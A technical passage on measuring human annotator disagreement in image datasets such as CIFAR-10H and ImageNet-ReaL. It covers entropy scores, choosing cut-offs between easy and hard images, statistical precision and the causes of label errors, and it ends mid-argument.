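The share of images with any disagreement means little without the number of annotators per image. Because the two datasets differ in that number, the same people looking at the same clear images would seem to disagree about most of them in one dataset and hardly any in the other.

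Singh and Pakrashi counted 3,565 unanimous images among the 10,000 in CIFAR-10H, or 35.7%, which is almost exactly the share expected from the 2% slip rate. Slips alone could therefore account for the number of images with at least one dissenter, but this doesn't mean that all the disagreement in CIFAR-10H is due to slips.

The dissenting votes are too clustered for slips to be the only cause. Slips alone would give about 35 of the 10,000 images five or more dissenters out of 51. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, found 441 images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed, which means at least five dissenters each. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, report that CIFAR-10H's annotators matched the original label 95% of the time on average. If the other 5% of votes were spread evenly over all the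 images, only about 7% of the images would be unanimous. The actual share is five times as high, so some images must receive far more than their share of the dissenting votes.

A mixture of clear and contested images fits better. For example, if a fifth of the images were contested and never got unanimous answers, a slip rate of about 1.6% on the rest would produce the observed unanimity rate of 35.7%. Other mixtures would fit equally well, so this doesn't establish how many images are ambiguous.

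Small scores call for caution when choosing a cut-off between easy and hard images, because they may come from accidental slips. At a slip rate of 2%, about 37% of clear images would have exactly one dissenter and 19% exactly two, but only 2% would have four or more. Ten dissenters would be very unlikely to be accidental.

### Conflicting counts of unanimous images

Cheng and colleagues write that more than 80% of CIFAR-10H images have a unanimous label from about 50 annotators. Taken literally, this contradicts Singh and Pakrashi's count of 35.7%.

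Collins and colleagues observe that about 77.2% of CIFAR-10H images have votes "on only two labels". The share of unanimous images can't be above 77.2% if this means at most two labels, which would include unanimous images, or above 22.8% if it means exactly two. Either way, 80% is too high, and 35.7% is possible only if the phrase means at most two.

The most likely explanation is that Cheng and colleagues counted agreement on each class separately, rather than on each image as a whole. Just before giving their figure, they split the ten-class problem into ten yes-or-no problems, such as "cat or not cat". An image with votes for only cat and dog is then unanimous on eight of the ten problems, because nobody chose the other eight classes.

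This explanation works numerically. Suppose 35.7% of images have votes for one class, about 42% have votes for two, and about 23% have votes for three or more. Annotators are then unanimous on all ten problems for images in the first group and on eight for images in the second. If each image in the third group has votes for exactly three classes, annotators are unanimous on seven problems for those images, and the overall rate of unanimity is about 85%. The rate stays above 80% as long as images in the third group average no more than five classes.

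Cheng and colleagues don't say that they counted this way, so it remains a guess. Tallying the individual answers in the TensorFlow release would settle the question. In the meantime, 35.7% is the better figure to use because it comes with a full breakdown of the 10,000 images and is consistent with what Collins and colleagues observed.

### Drawing equal numbers of votes

The simplest correction for unequal numbers of annotators is to use the same number of votes for every image. The differences matter a little even within CIFAR-10H, where images have between 47 and 63 votes. If annotators mislabel clear images 2% of the time, 39% of clear images with 47 votes would be unanimous, compared with 28% of those with 63. A single dissenting vote also produces a higher entropy when there are fewer votes: 0.103 nats with 47 votes, compared with 0.082 with 63.

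A researcher can draw 47 votes at random from each image, calculate the score, repeat this many times and take the average. To compare CIFAR-10H with a dataset that has five votes per image, the researcher would draw five instead. If an image has one dissenting vote among 51, a draw of five includes that vote about 10% of the time. A single draw gives a score of either 0 or 0.500 nats, and the average over many draws is 0.049 nats.

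The method makes the average level of disagreement in the two datasets comparable, but it doesn't make individual scores in the smaller dataset more reliable, because those images have only five votes each. It also doesn't remove annotators' accidental errors or the difference between choosing one class and judging several labels.

### Modelling the annotators and the images

A statistical model can give less weight to dissent from careless people. The Dawid-Skene method that Beyer and colleagues used for ReaL estimates how reliable each annotator is, but it has no term for the difficulty of an image. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds one. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the probability that annotator j labels image i correctly is

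1 / (1 + e^(−αⱼβᵢ))

where αⱼ is the annotator's ability and βᵢ is how easy the image is. If βᵢ is zero, even a very able annotator is right only half the time. As βᵢ rises, anyone with positive ability becomes almost certain to be right. As with Dawid-Skene, an algorithm estimates these numbers and the true labels in turn.

Under GLAD, a careful annotator with an ability of 3 mislabels an easy image (β = 2) about 0.25% of the time and a hard one (β = 0.3) about 29% of the time. For a careless annotator with an ability of 1, the rates are about 12% and 43%. A mistake is therefore 117 times as likely on the hard image as on the easy one for the careful annotator, but less than four times as likely for the careless one. Because of this difference, GLAD can give a careful annotator's dissent more weight as evidence that an image is difficult, whereas entropy counts all dissenting votes equally.

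CIFAR-10H suits such a model quite well, because each annotator labelled 200 images and the release identifies who gave which answer. But GLAD assumes that every image has one correct class, so an ambiguous image and an image with one correct answer that most people miss can both get a low β. Like Dawid-Skene, GLAD can infer the wrong class when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, and it would then rate the image as easy.

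There are many other ways to combine votes, and none is clearly best. *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) compares eight methods of making soft labels on four language and vision tasks. In most settings, averaging the soft labels from different methods gave classifiers better uncertainty estimates than relying on one method. The choice mattered most with highly subjective labels and a moderate amount of training data.

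Cheng and colleagues also compared methods, using neural networks as simulated annotators for CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained on soft labels from Dawid-Skene or GLAD made fewer errors than those trained on the single best label from the same method. Training on all the individual labels worked better still, but this approach had an advantage because the simulated annotators followed exactly the kind of model the researchers then fitted. Both studies measure how useful soft labels are for training, which is related to, but not the same as, how well they rank images by difficulty.

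### Asking each annotator for probabilities

CIFAR-10H's annotators had no way to express how unsure they were, and no model of their votes can recover that information. Collins and colleagues therefore asked people how sure they were.

They recruited 248 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and collected about six responses for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Of these, 886 were the images with the highest entropy in CIFAR-10H. The researchers called the new dataset CIFAR-10S. Each annotator gave:

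1. the most probable class, with a probability between 0 and 100;
2. optionally, the second most probable class, with its probability;
3. any classes that the image definitely didn't show.

These answers often leave some probability unassigned. If someone says 70% truck and 20% automobile, 10% remains. Collins and colleagues divided it equally among the classes that the annotator hadn't ruled out, then averaged the resulting distributions over annotators.

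The entropy of this average has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of each person's distribution + disagreement between people

Suppose half the annotators are certain that an image shows a cat and the other half are certain it shows a dog. The average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, all of which comes from disagreement between people. If every annotator instead answers 50% cat and 50% dog, the average is the same, but all the entropy comes from doubt within each person. CIFAR-10H can't be used to distinguish these cases, because each click counts as complete certainty, so the first part of the sum is always zero. CIFAR-10S can, at least in principle, though the researchers mainly used the averages.

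CIFAR-10S reproduced much of CIFAR-10H's ranking with about six annotators per image instead of 51. The two sets of entropies had a correlation of 0.596. This may understate the agreement, because most of the images came from the high end of the CIFAR-10H scale, and a narrow range of scores usually lowers a correlation. Some of the difference is intended, since CIFAR-10S includes doubt that CIFAR-10H misses.

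The CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10H soft labels were about equally useful for training. Collins and colleagues trained classifiers on about 7,000 images, varying only the labels of 900 of them, and compared the classifiers' outputs with human label distributions for other images. The average loss (lower is better) was 1.37 with CIFAR-10S labels, 1.33 with CIFAR-10H labels and 2.03 with one-hot labels.

Using fewer annotators didn't save time. A CIFAR-10S response took a median of 32 seconds per image, while a CIFAR-10H response took about 1.8 seconds. Six CIFAR-10S responses therefore take about 192 seconds, and 51 CIFAR-10H responses take about 92. The CIFAR-10S method makes more sense when annotators are scarce, such as when they must be medical specialists. It would be difficult to use on ImageNet because nobody can go through 1,000 classes and rule out the impossible ones.

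The probabilities people report are also imperfect. Collins and colleagues point out that "50%" may mean different things to different people. The instructions also asked annotators to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond. This can make the answers more representative, but it makes it harder to separate a person's own doubt from their guess about how much others will disagree. Someone who was sure that an image showed a frog might still report 70% because they expected it to confuse other people.

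## Dividing the test set into easy and hard images

A disagreement score ranks individual images, but accuracy and calibration are measured over groups, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off between easy and hard images. CIFAR-10H has no obvious cut-off. The most popular label gets 95.44% of an image's votes on average, according to *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020), so most images have similarly low disagreement scores. A small change in the cut-off can move thousands of them from one group to the other.

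### Published cut-offs

The simplest division separates unanimous images, which all annotators labeled the same way, from contested ones, which they didn't. Mucsányi and colleagues used it to test whether classifiers are more uncertain about contested images. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Singh and Pakrashi counted 6,435 contested images among the 10,000 in CIFAR-10H, many of them presumably contested because annotators made accidental errors.

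Mucsányi and colleagues also show examples of easy ImageNet-ReaL images, with no annotator disagreement, and hard ones, with high disagreement. The examples illustrate the difference well, but readers can't reconstruct the hard group because the authors don't specify how much disagreement counts as high.

When Collins and colleagues chose images for CIFAR-10S, they treated an entropy of at least 0.25 as high, which gave them their 886 hardest images, and an entropy of at most 0.1 as low. Leaving out the images in between keeps doubtful cases out of both groups, but the cutoffs are still a bit arbitrary. For example, an image with one dissenting vote has an entropy just below 0.1 nats if it has 51 votes in total, but just above if it has 47.

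Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, divided images into three entropy bins: zero, positive but below 0.1705 (the median of the positive entropies), and above 0.1705. Cheng and colleagues instead kept only the images with less than 90% agreement.

| Source | Easy | Hard | Size of the hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mucsányi and colleagues, AUROC test | Unanimous | At least one dissenter | 6,435 in all of CIFAR-10H |
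| Collins and colleagues | Entropy up to 0.1 | Entropy of 0.25 or more | 886 |
| Sevetlidis | Entropy of zero | Entropy above 0.1705 | About half of the non-unanimous images |
| Cheng and colleagues | None | At most 90% agreement | 441 |

The median entropy of 0.1705 reflects little disagreement. An image has this entropy if it received 49 votes and two of them went to the same wrong class. With 51 votes, two dissenters who choose the same class give 0.165, just below the median, and two who choose different classes give 0.193, just above it. Two unrelated slips can therefore put a clear image in the top bin. A cut at five or six dissenters would give a smaller but much more convincing group of hard images.

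*CROWDLAB* (2022), which presents a method for combining annotators' labels, has a benchmark called Hardest that is a subset of CIFAR-10H's annotations rather than its images. The paper describes agreement in the full dataset as unrealistically high for testing such methods. It also reports results on the complete data and on a random subset with one to five annotations per image. Repeating an analysis with several cut-offs is also useful when dividing images into easy and hard groups, since a result that appears with only one cut-off is probably fragile.

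### Adding annotators on the contested images

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier learns more from every annotator's answer than from the majority vote alone. On the full CIFAR-10H dataset they saw little difference. This is unsurprising, because when annotators are unanimous the two kinds of label are identical. They therefore repeated the comparison on contested images:

1. They kept the images on which at most 90% of annotators gave the same answer to a yes-or-no problem such as "cat or not cat".
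2. They used a network trained on ImageNet to summarize each image as 40 numbers.
3. They trained simple classifiers on these numbers, using the answers of between 1 and 45 annotators. One version learned from all the answers and the other from the majority vote.
4. They tested the classifiers on images held out of training, and ran the whole procedure 100 times.

Classification error was the share of annotators' answers that differed from the classifier's. It fell for both versions of the classifier as the number of annotators increased, but less for the version trained on majority votes.

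The researchers' theory also predicts that adding annotators worsens the calibration of a classifier trained on majority votes. Suppose 60% of people would call a blurry animal a cat. A single annotator says "cat" 60% of the time, but the majority vote is "cat" 68% of the time with five annotators and about 91% of the time with 45. A classifier trained on the majority votes of 45 annotators learns to be about 91% confident in an answer that 40% of people reject. Across the researchers' experiments, classifiers trained on majority votes were poorly calibrated, and training on all the answers improved calibration.

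It is safest to treat the figure of 441 images as a minimum. The 90% rule applies to one yes-or-no problem at a time, so 441 may be the number of contested images for a single class, such as cat. More CIFAR-10H images than that would then have no class with over 90% of the votes. A rough calculation also suggests a higher number. If there were only 441 such images, and the other non-unanimous images had two dissenters each on average, about half the votes on the 441 would have to go against the most popular label to bring the overall average down to 95.44%. That much disagreement is implausible across the whole group.

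### Where the contrast is concentrated

Sevetlidis studied what a classifier loses when it learns only the majority label. One comparison uses an idealized predictor that is given only each image's majority label. For every image with the majority label "cat", it outputs the average human label distribution across all such images. Its accuracy is 100% by construction, so any errors must be in its probabilities.

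He measured that failure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution q matches the human label distribution p, and grows as they differ:

KL = Σ p(c) ln [p(c) / q(c)]

The average was 0.095 nats over the 2,000 test images, 0.144 over the half with the highest entropy and 0.497 over the top tenth. The averages for the remaining images follow by subtraction:

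| Test images, ranked by entropy | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.497 |
| Next 40% | 0.056 |
| Bottom 50% | 0.046 |

The top tenth of images accounts for about half of the total loss, while the next 40% hardly differ from the bottom half. (The predictor has some loss even on unanimous images, because it never gives a class 100%.) With the same predictor and images, splitting at the median would therefore show a threefold difference in average loss, while comparing the top tenth with the rest would show a tenfold difference.

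Sevetlidis also trained real classifiers. One learned from human label distributions throughout. Another learned its internal features from majority labels, and then only its final layers were retrained on the human distributions. The first had a lower average KL (0.622 compared with 0.789), including on the high-entropy images. However, it also matched the majority label more often (77% compared with 70%), so some of its lead may come from being a better classifier overall. Both were weak by CIFAR-10 standards because they had only 6,000 training images.

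### Why equal-sized bins fail

Researchers often divide a ranking into bins of equal size, such as quarters. This gives every bin the same statistical precision, but it doesn't work when many images have the same score.

CIFAR-10H has 3,565 images with an entropy of zero. If the test set is split into quarters of 2,500 images, 2,500 of these fill the first quarter and the other 1,065 go into the second. The votes don't determine which ones, so the software may decide by their order in the file. The second quarter would then contain both images with some disagreement and images with none. With ten bins, the first three would contain only unanimous images, and any difference between them would be noise.

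Sevetlidis ran into this problem, so he gave the zeros their own bin and divided only the positive values at their median. The problem is worse for ImageNet ReaL-H, where the unreviewed images, more than half of the dataset, all score zero. The median is therefore zero, and the images can't be divided into equal halves by score.

Equal-width bins keep images with the same score together, but the highest bins can be nearly empty. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* reports accuracy across equal-width entropy bins but excludes the images that annotators disagreed on most, five from one wildlife test set and three from another, because there were too few to fill a bin.

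### When to keep the score continuous

Any cut-off between easy and hard images discards information about how much annotators disagreed. An image with six dissenters and one with 25 may both count as hard, while an image with five counts as easy. If there are enough images, it is better to plot accuracy against the number of dissenters, with an error bar at each point. The plot shows whether accuracy declines steadily or drops suddenly, and readers can choose their own cut-off.

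If the model also gives each image a score, such as its uncertainty, a researcher can use a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same images and needs no cut-off. It is 1 if the orderings match exactly, 0 if they have no overall tendency to agree, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Mucsányi and colleagues note that the best achievable correlation is below 1 because many images have the same disagreement score, while a model's uncertainties rarely tie.

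A correlation also doesn't show which images produced it. The researchers ranked uncertainty methods by their correlation with human entropy, and then by how well they separated unanimous from contested images. On CIFAR-10H the two rankings were the same except for one method. The correlations there may have mostly reflected the difference between some disagreement and none, or the methods may have been about equally good at ordering the contested images. On ImageNet the rankings differed considerably, so choosing between two groups of images and a continuous score can change which method looks best.

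Grouping images by difficulty is still useful for calibration, which can't be measured on a single image, and for explaining results to people who don't work with correlations. A researcher with enough space should report both the grouped results and the correlation.

### How precise a small group is

A strict cut-off makes the hard group more clearly hard, but also smaller. If a model is right on a share a of n images, the standard error of its accuracy is

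√(a(1 − a) / n)

If a model classifies 400 hard images with 80% accuracy, the standard error of that accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 76% to 84%. For 9,600 easy images and 97% accuracy, the standard error is only 0.17 points.

The 17-point gap between the groups is therefore far too large to be due to chance. But a second model that gets 82% on the hard group would have only eight more correct answers out of 400. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference.

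Since both models are tested on the same images, a paired comparison is more precise. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If there are 40 of these, and the second model is right on 24 and the first on 16, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. A difference of 2 points could still easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images, and CIFAR-10H doesn't have many more contested images unless "contested" is defined more loosely.

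### Comparing groups with the same class mix

Annotators disagree more on some classes than others. Singh and Pakrashi found that when annotators disagree, the two most common labels are usually related classes, such as deer and horse or cat and dog. A hard group will therefore tend to contain many more of these animals than an easy group.

This can create a gap that has nothing to do with disagreement about individual images. Suppose a model gets 85% of cats right and 97% of everything else, however much people disagree about the particular image. If cats make up half of the hard group and 5% of the easy group, its accuracy is:

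- **Hard group:** 0.50 × 85% + 0.50 × 97% = 91.0%
- **Easy group:** 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 97% = 96.4%

The model appears to do 5.4 points worse on hard images, but a hard cat is no harder for it than an easy cat.

One way to equalize the class mix is to pair every hard image with a randomly chosen easy image of the same class. Another is to calculate accuracy for each class in both groups, then average the classes using the same weights for each group. Averaging uses all the images, but it becomes unstable if a class has only three or four hard ones. Taking the most contested 5% of every class as the hard group would also equalize the mix, but a truck image could then count as hard with far less disagreement than a cat image.

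Matching easy and hard images by class is fairly easy in CIFAR-10, which has exactly 1,000 test images per class. Class sizes change little when majority labels replace the original ones. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) reports sizes between 981 and 1,015. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and some classes may have no easy images or no hard ones, so a researcher would have to match on broader categories, such as dogs or vehicles.

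Matching easy and hard images by class changes what the gap between them measures. Cats look like dogs at low resolution, which may make them hard for models as well as people, and matching removes that part of the effect. The unmatched gap is the right number for predicting how a model will do on contested images in their natural mix of classes, but the matched gap is better evidence that disagreement about a particular image carries information beyond its class.

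### Using different votes for grouping and scoring

If a study uses the same votes to group images and to judge models, images with unusually many accidental annotator errors end up in the hard group, and those errors then count against the models.

Take an extreme case in which every image is perfectly clear, each has 50 votes, and annotators slip 2% of the time. The model always predicts the right class, and its score is the share of votes that match its prediction. A researcher takes 25 of the votes for each image and calls the image hard if any of them dissents. About 40% of the images become hard. The score then depends on which votes the researcher uses:

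| Votes used for scoring | Easy group | Hard group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 25 | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| The other 25 | 98% | 98% | None |

The 5-point gap is entirely an artefact of how the images were divided. All the images are equally clear, and the hard ones are just those where an annotator happened to make a mistake in the first 25 votes. The other 25 votes are independent of those mistakes, so they give the correct answer.

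If images really do differ in difficulty, scoring the model on separate votes shrinks the gap between easy and hard images but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose 80% of the images are clear, with 2% of votes dissenting, and 20% are contested, with 20% dissenting. A researcher calls an image hard if at least three of its first 25 votes dissent. Scored on those same votes, the model matches 98.0% of votes in the easy group and 79.1% in the hard group, a gap of 19.0 points before rounding. Scored on the other 25 votes, it matches 97.6% and 81.0%, a gap of 16.6 points.

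Peterson and colleagues collected at least 47 votes for every image, so splitting an image's votes in half leaves at least 23 in each half. The researcher should split the votes at random many times and average the results, so that they don't depend on a single split. Sorting images by 23 votes is still less reliable than sorting them by 47. Splitting ImageNet-ReaL's five answers per label would leave groups of two and three, which are too small to be much use.

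The precaution matters whenever a study scores models against the votes, whether it uses the full distribution of human labels or only the majority label. It matters less when the study measures accuracy on the original labels, which CIFAR-10H's annotators didn't produce. It also matters less when the study compares two models within one group, because the same accidental votes count against both.

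### What to report

Some papers already give many of the details needed to reproduce a split. Tao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10H into 5,000 images for adjusting a classifier's confidence and 5,000 for evaluating it. They report using stratified sampling, which preserves the proportions of chosen categories in each part, with a random seed of 42. Sevetlidis gives the proportions for training, validation and testing (60%, 20% and 20%), the seed for that split (123) and the seeds for training. A seed reproduces a split only if the code and the order of the images are also the same, so a published list of image numbers is safer.

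To make an easy and hard split reproducible, a report should state:

- which release of the votes it used, which annotators it excluded, and how it treated images that nobody reviewed;
- the formula for the disagreement score, including the base of the logarithm (the camera-trap study uses base 2, so its entropies are 1.44 times as large as they would be in nats);
- the exact cut-off, which group gets images that fall on it, and what happened to any images in the middle;
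- the number of images in each group, in total and per class, and any matching or weighting;
- which votes formed the groups, which votes scored the models, and how many random divisions it averaged over;
- whether "correct" means the original label, the majority label or any accepted label;
- the standard error of each result, and of each difference between models;
- the image numbers in each group, or the code and seeds that produce them.

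## Checking why annotators disagreed on the hard images

Annotators may disagree about an image because it is blurry, because it shows two things, because two classes mean the same thing, or because someone wasn't paying attention. A disagreement score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Before using the hard group to test models, a researcher should look at some of its images and work out why annotators disagreed.

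### Six causes of disagreement

| Cause | How to recognize it | What it makes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Too little visual detail | Even a specialist with plenty of time can't decide | Recognizing the image |
| Too little knowledge | Specialists agree with each other, other people don't | Recognizing the image, for most people |
| Several objects | People name different things, all of them visible | Only choosing a label |
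| Overlapping classes | Two class definitions fit the same object | Only choosing a label |
| Careless answers | Isolated votes for implausible classes, often very quick or from the same few people | Nothing |
| Label error | The original label fits nothing in the image | Nothing, but correct answers count as wrong |

Votes alone often can't show whether annotators disagreed because the image lacked detail or because they lacked knowledge. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) asked an expert to relabel four ImageNet classes of weasel-like animals for *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. The original label was right for 68% of the "mink" images, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% (one image out of 50) of "black-footed ferret".

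Most of the mink images that the expert didn't confirm lacked detail. The expert called 30% of the class ambiguous, for example because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden. Labeling the ferret images correctly mostly required knowledge. The expert identified 80% of them as domestic ferrets, which have no ImageNet class. Ordinary annotators might split their votes in the same way on both kinds of image.

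Non-experts may not notice that an image lacks detail, because they don't know which details matter. In the follow-up study by Beyer and colleagues, annotators judging models' apparent mistakes could call an image illegible, but none did.

A sharp image can also contain too little information to determine the correct label. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of people with a white, creamy substance on their skin. A festival in the background suggests body paint in one, and a beach suggests sunscreen in the other, but the substance could be either one in both photographs.

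Overlapping classes are partly a product of how ImageNet was built. In WordNet, the dictionary behind the class list, a "sunglass" is a lens for starting fires with sunlight. Kisel and colleagues explain that this definition was lost during collection, and the class filled up with pictures of sunglasses. Other classes include one another, such as "tub" and "bathtub". *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) separates such problems from wrong labels. In its examples, "mushroom" is too broad for a picture of an agaric but not false, whereas "stopwatch" is wrong for a digital watch.

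Kisel and colleagues found 151 classes that overlap or usually appear together. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with class names, scored 73.5% on these classes and 86.6% on the others. So overlapping classes can both make annotators disagree and lower a model's score, even when the object is clear. A researcher who saw only the votes and the scores might conclude that the same images are difficult for people and models.

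Label errors don't cause disagreement by themselves. A mislabelled image ends up in the hard group only if the score uses the original label or the image confuses people for some other reason.

The mix of causes probably differs a lot between the two datasets. CIFAR-10H has ten everyday classes that hardly overlap and take little knowledge to recognize, and Tao and colleagues describe its ambiguous images as typically low-resolution and fitting several classes. Missing detail and careless answers should therefore explain most of its disagreement. On ImageNet, all six causes are common enough to matter.

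### Labels judged one at a time

ImageNet's original annotators judged one class at a time, without knowing what the other classes were. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested how this affects the answers. They took ten random validation images from every class, 10,000 in all. For each image, they combined the original label with the top five predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels. Annotators then judged each label in isolation, as in the original procedure.

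For nearly 40% of the images, annotators selected another label at least as often as the original one. For more than 70%, they selected another label at least half as often as the original.

The 40% includes images where both labels are right and images where people accepted a wrong label because it sounded plausible, so it isn't an error rate. Even when annotators saw only one object in an image, between them they often accepted as many as ten classes for it. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and most people would say yes to several of them if asked about one at a time.

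In a second stage, Tsipras and colleagues showed new annotators the most popular labels side by side. The annotators had to choose one label for each distinct object and identify the main object. They selected far fewer labels, so the way the question was asked had caused much of the earlier confusion. ImageNet-ReaL's annotators also saw competing labels together, but they could accept any number of them for one object.

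In the second stage, annotators also found more than one object in 2,156 of the 10,000 images. In 650 of those, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the original label. For example, an image labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, may mostly show a military uniform.

Tsipras and colleagues found that every model they tested was more than ten percentage points less accurate on images with several objects when scored against the original labels. The drop almost disappeared when they accepted the label of any object in the image, because the models had mostly been naming an object that was there. If a group of hard images includes many with several objects, much of the low accuracy on that group may come from accepting only the original label.

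Annotators' lack of knowledge can have the opposite effect. They confused classes within the same broad category more often than a standard classifier did, especially dog breeds. A model trained on thousands of labelled dogs may do well on images that ordinary annotators disagree on, so including those images could make the gap between the easy and hard groups look too small.

### ReImageNet

The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, called ReImageNet, is the most thorough so far. The researchers trained seven annotators instead of using a crowdsourcing platform. The work went roughly as follows:

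1. The researchers divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related ones, so that an annotator could compare the classes most likely to cause confusion.
2. Before labelling anything, the annotator looked through the images in each class, consulted reference works and wrote a working definition.
3. For each image, the annotator drew a box around every object from an ImageNet class that stood out at first sight. A detector suggested boxes, and OpenCLIP suggested 20 classes with example images.
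4. An annotator who was unsure could say so and list several candidates. If an image showed no ImageNet class, there was an option for that too.
5. The researchers sometimes gave the same images to several annotators to check their consistency.
6. In a second pass, which was still going on when they published, annotators revisited the images with the final guidelines and suggestions from stronger models.

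Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. Of all images, 3.8% show none of the ImageNet classes, and another 8.3% show at least one class but have an original label that names the wrong one. The 33.3% of images with several valid labels are counted separately, because the original label is one of the valid ones for most of them.

The 33.3% also depends on the rule for which objects to label. The annotators first tried to label every visible object, including cars a few dozen pixels wide that they could identify only from context. The labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the researchers changed the rule to objects that people notice right away. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier relabelling by the same group, found several labels on about 40% of images in 625 selected classes.

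All the annotators were European and none was a wildlife expert. A mistaken class definition would affect every image in the class, and the models' suggestions may have biased people's answers. Volkov and colleagues also cite the earlier relabelling, in which the trained annotators changed or extended their own labels about half the time when OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with them on difficult images.

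Other relabellings don't agree very well with this one. Guo compared ReImageNet with ImageNet-ReaL on 48,912 images and found that they give the same verdict on the original label for 86% of them. This sounds reassuring until one looks only at the suspected errors:

| Original label is wrong according to | Images |
|---|---|
| Both | 3,008 |
| ReImageNet only | 2,402 |
| ImageNet-ReaL only | 4,448 |

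ReaL and ReImageNet agree on only 31% of the labels that at least one of them rejects. One reason is that ReaL counts a label as wrong whenever its annotators accepted none of the proposed classes. ReImageNet is probably right more often, given the training and time its annotators had, but researchers shouldn't treat it as the final answer on any single image.

ReImageNet records what its annotators settled on, not how a crowd would have voted, so it also doesn't replace ReaL's individual answers. It is most useful for explaining why annotators disagreed. If an image has a high disagreement score in ReaL and several boxes in ReImageNet, the number of objects is a likely cause.

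### How corrected labels change model scores

All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested scored higher with the new labels, but by very different amounts:

| Kind of model | Number tested | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ImageNet's training labels | 4 | 0.05 to 1.2 points |
| Matches images with class names | 3 | 2.3 to 3.0 points |
| General-purpose multimodal model | 3 | 5.1 to 6.1 points |

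Part of these gains comes from more lenient scoring, since a model can match any of five labels on an image with five valid ones. Volkov and colleagues therefore also tested the models on crops containing exactly one labelled object. EVA-02, the best of the ten on full images, fell from 91.4% to 77.8%. Some of that drop is due to lost context and smaller objects, so it doesn't measure leniency alone.

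On the 2,763 images whose one valid label differs from the original, GPT-5.4 got 46% right and EVA-02 got 36%, although EVA-02 was 16 points ahead on single-label images whose original label was correct. EVA-02 has presumably learned to reproduce some of ImageNet's mistakes. Using the original labels could therefore favour the wrong model if a hard group contains many label errors.

An older study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), found a larger reversal when it ranked 34 models on ImageNet images whose labels people had corrected. The large model NASNet fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

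This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because the corrected label was always the class ResNet-50 had predicted, which favored similar models. ResNet-50 rose to second place. Across the full validation set, removing the errors hardly changed the models' ranking.

### Label errors in CIFAR-10

Northcutt and colleagues also looked for label errors in CIFAR-10's test set. They used confident learning, which flags an image when a model's predictions make its label look unlikely, after allowing for how often the model confuses each pair of classes. The model made predictions only for images it hadn't been trained on. The method flagged 275 of the 10,000 images.

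Five people then looked at each flagged image and said whether they saw the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three people saw the given label. This left 54 images:

| What the five people decided | Images |
|---|---|
| Most chose the model's suggestion | 18 |
| Most saw neither class | 4 |
| Most saw both classes | 0 |
| No majority for any answer | 32 |

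The usual figure of 54 label errors is too high in one respect, because it includes 32 images that are ambiguous, in that people couldn't agree on an answer. Only 18 images have a clear replacement label.

These errors can explain very little of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H. Even if all 54 images were among the 886 with the highest entropy, they would make up only 6% of that group, and the 18 with a clear replacement would make up 2%. The 54 images would make up at most 12% of the 441 that Cheng and colleagues selected for low agreement.

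Northcutt and colleagues may have missed errors, because they checked only the images that a model had flagged. CIFAR-10H allows a check that doesn't depend on a model. Guo compared its majority labels with the original labels and found that they differed on 0.8% of the test set, or about 80 images. Even if all of these were among the 886 hard images, they would make up only 9% of them, and some are probably easy images with a wrong label.

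As on ImageNet, label errors in CIFAR-10 are much more common among the images that models get wrong. Guo kept only the images that several strong classifiers all got wrong. This left between 13 and 36 images, depending on the classifiers, and about half were mislabelled.

ImageNet has more label errors. Northcutt and colleagues flagged 5,440 images and confirmed errors in 2,916 of them. Experts then reviewed a sample of both flagged and unflagged images, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, and found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that closer to 20% of the validation set has label errors.

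More than half of the problems in unflagged images were a second valid label. If we count only images where the original label doesn't apply, the same expert review implies an error rate of about 9%, reasonably close to ReImageNet's 12%.

### The images ImageNet-ReaL's annotators never saw

Annotators reviewed every hard image in ImageNet-ReaL. They never saw 25,111 images, about half of the dataset. A researcher who treats those images as easy is relying only on models' agreement with the original labels.

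This is circular if the researcher then uses the groups to test whether models do better on images that are easy for people. Each of the six models that proposed the labels must score 100% on the unseen images by the original labels, since a single wrong prediction would have sent the image to annotators. BiT-L, one of the six, scored 87.55% on the whole validation set, so it must have scored about 75% on the reviewed images, a 25-point gap that doesn't depend on how hard people find the images.

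Models outside the six have a similar advantage, because different classifiers tend to succeed on the same images. Take an invented model that gets 99% of the unseen images right and 76% of the reviewed ones. Suppose annotators disagreed about half of the reviewed images, but the model does equally well on both halves, so human disagreement has no effect on it at all:

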